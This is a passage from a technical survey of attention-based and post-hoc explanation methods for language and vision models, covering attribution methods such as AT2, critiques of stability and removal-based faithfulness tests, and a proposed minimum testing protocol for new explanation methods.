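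| Method | QuoteSum, accuracy | QuoteSum, drop | VERI-GRAN, accuracy | VERI-GRAN, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 80.4% | 5.85 | 67.1% | 3.47 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 4.08 | 70.9% | 2.39 |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 6.17 | 84.6% | 3.48 |

On VERI-GRAN, plain attention agreed with people more often than hidden-state similarity did, but the evidence it chose had much less effect on the model. The two tests used different answers, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a method trained to meet one criterion may not meet the other. Adding grammar improved both, and on QuoteSum the drop came close to the 6.41 that an exhaustive search achieved.

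Attention from a different model worked equally well. When Llama 2 supplied the attention weights for answers that Qwen2 had written, the drop on QuoteSum was 6.18 instead of 6.17. Ding and colleagues see this as an advantage because it allows citations for models whose weights are secret. The result also suggests that the method mostly finds matching text rather than anything specific to Qwen2's computation. Matching text is easy to find in these datasets because the answers mostly quote the documents directly.

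Attention can also help a model write its own citations. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. Switching off the model's attention component lowered citation F1 by 17%.

### New tasks, new models and new seeds

AT2's coefficients carry over well to new tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version on a general collection of instructions and another on examples from the test task, and the two performed similarly. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were whole sentences.

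Transfer to new models is harder, because their heads need not match. The heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so the coefficients must be learned separately for each model. ExpNet has not been tested on this problem, since its three classifiers were all fine-tuned from the same BERT and their corresponding heads started with the same weights. Its success across tasks is therefore not evidence that it would work on a BERT pretrained with a different seed.

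*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) independently tests AT2's published coefficients. It traces statements in long conversations, where the model also calls external tools, back to the messages they depended on. Applying an attribution method once tends to find only the most recent message that repeats the information, so the procedure applies the method again to each message it finds until it reaches something the user wrote. The table gives F1 scores for the recovered links between messages on TauBench, a set of customer-service conversations.

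| Model | Average, applied once | AT2, applied once | Average, repeated | AT2, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 55.0 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.7 | 18.0 | 52.3 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 53.4 |

Tracing back repeatedly mattered far more than choosing between AT2 and averaged attention. With repeated tracing, AT2 did better on three models but much worse on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models for which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had reported good results.

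AT2 learned to predict the effects of removals, but the benchmark scores it against reference links that language models produced, with some human checking. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, so the four models in the table were processing another model's text. On a second set of conversations, real removals for each statement scored between 65.1 and 67.0, compared with 65.7 to 73.0 for averaged attention, so even perfect predictions of removal effects would not guarantee a good score. The results do show that learned coefficients are not always a safe replacement for a plain average.

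AT2 cannot handle some newer models because they replace part of their attention with linear attention, a variant that uses less compute and does not calculate a separate softmax weight for each pair of tokens. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that handles both ordinary and linear attention. It passes slopes back from the response to the input and gives each token a positive or negative score, without learning coefficients for each head. On a model with ordinary attention, it had the best removal scores on most retrieval and reasoning tasks.

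None of these studies tested whether AT2's or ExpNet's scores stay the same after a trivial edit to the text or after retraining the model from a new seed. Tang and colleagues found that repeated runs of AT2 gave nearly identical results, but this only shows that the calculation is repeatable.

AT2's scores are weighted sums of attention weights, so they change when the attention weights do. Fluctuations that differ from head to head should partly cancel out, unless a few heads' coefficients make up most of the total. Retraining the model would require new coefficients, but two models with very different heads could still get similar scores if removing the same sentence affects both in the same way. Training AT2 on copies of one model trained from different seeds and comparing the scores would test this.

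## Whether the tests of these substitutes can be trusted

Claims that these substitutes are stable and faithful rest mostly on stability scores and removal tests. An explanation with no content can get a perfect stability score, and a developer can raise removal scores without changing the explanation. Agreement with another explanation method is also weak evidence, because methods that are each correct by their own definitions often disagree.

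### Stability scores and the constant vector

A constant vector, which gives every word the same score, is perfectly stable but explains nothing. In the three-word film review "gripping, funny, slow", each word gets 1/3. Swapping a word for a synonym, adding noise or retraining from a new seed leaves all three scores at 1/3, so the JSD between old and new scores is zero.

Checking that a substitute keeps the prediction close to the original does not reliably rule out uniform weights. Replacing the raw weights with uniform ones lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.838 to 0.718, which is a clear change. But a model trained with uniform weights adapts to them, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weight model did almost as well on SST as the one with normal attention.

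Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a small distance of the input, and note that a constant explanation always minimises it. They therefore pair it with a second measure, infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of scores, $f$ is the model's output, $x$ is the input and $I$ is a random perturbation large enough to matter. Good scores predict how far the output falls under the perturbation. Suppose each perturbation blanks the content of one randomly chosen word and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The logit then falls by 1.20, 0.54 or −0.10, depending on the word, and scores equal to those three numbers have an infidelity of zero. When each is rescaled to minimise its infidelity, raw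 attention has an infidelity of 0.03 and the constant vector has 0.28.

Requiring top-k overlap with raw attention also excludes the constant vector. Its scores are all tied, so choosing its top seven tokens means picking at random, and seven random tokens from a 179-token review would include on average only 4% of raw attention's top seven. But a strict overlap requirement also excludes any substitute that corrects a mistake in raw attention.

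A more direct check is to replace an important word. If a word that contributes nothing replaces "gripping" and keeps its weight of 0.6, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.61, so the first word's score should fall too. The constant vector fails this check, and so does raw attention in this example, because neither score changes.

Tests can also change the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomise a network's parameters layer by layer, starting from the output, and compare the heat map with the original after each step. In a second test, they shuffle the training labels, train a copy of the model until it fits more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of the model trained on the correct labels. An explanation of what the model learned should change in both tests.

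In the tests on image classifiers, plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the parameters were randomized. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Visual inspection was a poor way to spot problems. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signed scores had stopped correlating with the original scores almost immediately.

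The constant vector fails both tests. Raw attention and rollout fail the first step of the layer-by-layer test, because neither uses the output layer.

Passing the layer-by-layer test is only weak evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that they highlight what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters, and an arbitrary formula that uses the parameters would also pass.

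Nearly constant maps also occur in practice. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four kinds of image classifier to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, and explained each with a method suited to its design. In one convolutional network, GradCAM highlighted almost the same corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Removing pixels in the order GradCAM ranked them lowered the prediction hardly any faster than removing them at random (an area under the curve of 0.486 against 0.498).

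Yet the maps' stability score was 0.834 out of 1. A vision transformer with attention rollout scored only slightly higher, at 0.845, although its maps changed with the input and did far better than random removal (0.221 against 0.480). The stability test also puts good maps at a disadvantage here, because it rotates and shifts the wafer, and a map that follows the defect has to move with it.

### When an explanation should change

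Small changes in wording can also change how a model reaches its answer. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to tests that treat any difference in scores between two similar sentences as a fault of the explanation method. Such tests often require only that the predicted class stay the same, which would happen half the time with a two-way classifier choosing at random.

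Suppose a rarer synonym replaces "gripping" in the film review. The model has learned little about this word, so its contribution falls from 2 to 0.4 and the attention weights become 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The logit is now 0.08 + 1.35 − 0.05 = 1.38, and the probability of "positive" is 0.80 instead of 0.84. The prediction has hardly changed, but it now comes almost entirely from "funny", so an explanation that still ranked the first word highest would be stable but wrong.

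One can tell this case from real instability by blanking each word in both versions and comparing the effects. In the example, blanking the first word lowers the logit by 1.20 before the change but by only 0.08 after it, so the word's score should fall. If the effects had stayed the same, a large change in the scores would count against the method.

Averaging explanations over a region around the input is a standard way to make them less sensitive to small changes, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that it can drastically reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging reduced both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. Smoothing methods such as denoised diffusion smoothing need a faithfulness test at each noise level, because a certificate of stability can't show how much averaging is too much.

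### What a removal test measures

Deleting the top-ranked tokens from "The film is gripping and funny" may leave "The film is and". If the probability of "positive" then falls, the deleted words may have been important, or the broken text itself may have caused the drop.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They accept that, for one trained model, changing the words caused the fall, because nothing else changed. But they argue that the size of the fall depends on things people do not expect an explanation to reflect. Training shapes how a model responds to normal text, but its response to broken text depends much more on the random seed and other settings. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token,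 which the model never saw in training, so every importance score compares a real prediction with a more or less arbitrary one.

They then removed the same random tokens in five different ways from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten seeds for each model and dataset. Since the missing words were the same, differences in accuracy had to come from the method of removal. Replacing tokens with the mask token and hiding them from the attention layers lowered accuracy the least. Setting token vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.5 percentage points more. Deleting tokens, which is common in such tests, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more.

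The choice of removal method can also determine which explanation scores best. Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting words, with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. Higher is better in each column.

| Explanation | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
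|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal test is itself an explanation method, so it measures how closely another method agrees with it rather than how faithful that method is. They would stop using such tests to compare methods. That seems too strong, because the effect of a removal is a fact about the model's behaviour. But each test uses one kind of removal, which gives an advantage to methods built around that kind, as it did to AT2 in its own tests.

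### Raising the scores without better explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a developer can exploit removal tests. The researchers trained a second BERT model, a detector, to classify an input as a full text, only the text's top 10% of tokens, or the text without those tokens. The detector also predicts the class the original model assigned to the full text.

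For ordinary text, the combined system returns the original model's output, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. It gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when the input is only the top tokens and 0 when the input is the remaining text. The table shows the results on film reviews, with sufficiency converted so that lower is better.

| Scores | Comprehensiveness, before | After | Sufficiency, before | After |
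|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random scores with the detector had higher comprehensiveness than any real explanation method without it. The random-score rows for two of the datasets are identical, which suggests a copying error, but random scores came out ahead on all five. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the original model's confidence already averaged 86% when it was given only the top tokens.

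Someone would have to add such a detector deliberately, but retraining a model to use a substitute, as SEAT does, may also change how it responds to broken text. The model's scores can then rise for the same reason.

### Repairs and their costs

Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which accustoms the model to missing words. Every training batch also includes a copy of each text with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods. It lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points.

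Counterfactual training lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. It also reversed a ranking on the sentence pairs of SNLI. The Anchors method had better sufficiency than LIME in ordinary models (0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better) but worse after counterfactual training (0.31 against 0.27). Some published rankings may therefore depend on how models react to unfamiliar input.

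Counterfactual training must take place before the test, so the results describe the newly trained model and do not help someone who has to explain a finished one. This training would not stop deliberate cheating either, since a detector can still recognise a text with most of its words missing.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different fix for image models. They delete the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, then retrain the model. This requires separate training runs for each explanation method. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the model being explained.

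EVAL-X, a third repair, uses a separate model to evaluate the explanations. This model learns from randomly masked texts with their true labels, then predicts the label from the highlighted tokens alone. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

Hsia and colleagues defeated this test by highlighting the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data, without looking at how the model had used them. With ten such words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the original model's 92.5% on the full reviews for the explanations to pass. The evaluator's accuracy is also weak evidence about the original model, which plays no part in judging the highlights.

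### Why sound methods disagree

Some studies measure how well an explanation agrees with people or with another explanation method, instead of removing parts of the input. Ju and colleagues show why human highlights are a poor standard. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about passages. When they deleted the questions, the model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question little importance, which no human annotator would do.

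Explanation methods agree poorly with one another, too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives the reasons for disagreement in a small transformer with one layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward network. With a single head, the logit is $y=\sum_t a_tc_t$, where $a_t$ is a word's attention weight and $c_t$ its contribution before weighting. The gradient with respect to the word's vector $e_t$ has two parts:

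$$\nabla_{e_t}y=a_t\,u+a_t\,(c_t-y)\,r$$

Moving $e_t$ in the direction $u$ changes the word's contribution, and moving it in the direction $r$ changes its attention score. The second part is large for a word whose contribution is far from the weighted average, because moving attention towards or away from that word would change the output a lot.

LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the results. For long texts in which no word repeats, its score for a word is approximately

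$$\tfrac32\,\big(a_tc_t-a_\varnothing c_\varnothing\big)$$

where $c_\varnothing$ is the placeholder's contribution and $a_\varnothing$ is the weight it would get at that position in a text made only of placeholders.

The film review is too short for the LIME approximation to be accurate, but it shows how the formulas differ. Each word's vector is its contribution followed by a third of its attention score, so $u=(1,0)$ and $r=(0,3)$. The last row shows how much the logit falls when a word is missing and the other weights rescale.

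| Explanation | gripping | funny | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 1.59 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| LIME, placeholder contributes 0 | 1.80 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| LIME, placeholder contributes 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.06 | −0.90 |
| Deleting the word | 0.54 | 0.07 | −0.29 |

Ranked by absolute size, "slow" is last in three rows and second in the other three. All the calculations are correct, but the rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, LIME compares the word with a particular placeholder, and deletion redistributes its attention to the other words. The two LIME rows disagree only because they use different placeholders.

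The paper argues for gradients and LIME over attention weights because both account for the layer after attention and can show that a word counts against the prediction. That is a good argument in the case of this model, but the formulas do not carry over directly to deeper transformers, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

### Two audits from 2026

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heat-map methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The model was only 57% accurate on the 116 test scans. They removed image patches in order of importance, either by changing their brightness or by attention masking, which hides a patch from the transformer's attention layers. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for some of the methods; a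 smaller area is better.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Gradient rollout and GradCAM lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The clearest effect is that every method scores about as badly as random when the replacement patches are black, probably because the value used for black lies far outside the normal range and disrupts the model's predictions whichever patches it covers.

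They also separated methods that explain a particular class from those that give one map for all classes. GradCAM scored 0.336 when it explained one class, but 0.475 when they averaged its maps over the three classes, which was worse than the 0.407 for plain attention from the last layer. Averaging may damage the maps in other ways, but much of GradCAM's lead over attention seems to come from explaining a specific class.

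In the wafer study, the replacement did change the order. Jia and colleagues filled the removed pixels first with zeros, which represent the background, and then with a blurred copy of the surroundings. They also tested RISE with zeros. Lower values are again better.

| Network and its usual method | Zeros | Blur | RISE, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
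| Swin transformer, GradCAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet, GradCAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet, GradCAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Rollout on the vision transformer was clearly best in the test with zeros and second worst in the test with blur. Jia and colleagues consider zeros the better choice for wafers, because blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. RISE had by far the best scores, but it finds important pixels by setting random regions to zero, so the test with zeros suits it. On photographs of manufactured objects, RISE did worse than GradCAM on all three networks tested with GradCAM.

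Both teams want heat maps to come with quantitative measurements before anyone relies on them. Poolpol and colleagues recommend using attention masking for transformers and comparing class-specific methods separately. Jia and colleagues recommend first deciding what the explanation is for, then comparing it with random removal and RISE under more than one kind of replacement, and reporting those choices with the result.

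### A minimum test for a new substitute

These results suggest a minimum test for new substitutes. Passing it would rule out the failures described above, but it would not prove that a substitute is faithful.

1. **Keep the model fixed.** Compare the substitute with raw attention on the same trained model. If the substitute needs retraining, report the change in accuracy and test both rankings on the retrained model.
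2. **Include empty explanations.** Report every score for a constant vector and a random ranking too. A stability score counts only if the substitute also beats both on a test of faithfulness.
3. **Change the model.** Randomise the parameters layer by layer, and separately retrain on shuffled labels. The scores should change in both cases. Scores that ignore the output layer should not be presented as explanations of a particular class.
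4. **Change the text in two ways.** The scores should stay nearly the same after edits that leave the effect of blanking each word unchanged, and should move when an edit changes those effects.
5. **Remove words in at least two ways.** One should be attention masking or the mask token, and neither should be the procedure that produced the scores. Where possible, repeat the test on a model with counterfactual training. A claim to be better than another method should hold in all of these tests.
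6. **Compare like with like.** Test class-specific scores against other class-specific scores, use several training seeds, and publish the score for each text and the complete code, which the 2025 reproduction of denoised diffusion smoothing had to do without.

The removal tests need little computation. Testing one ranking on 500 texts takes 10,000 forward passes. This covers removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and, separately, keeping only those tokens, each with two kinds of replacement. Learning AT2's coefficients for one model takes more than six times as many passes.
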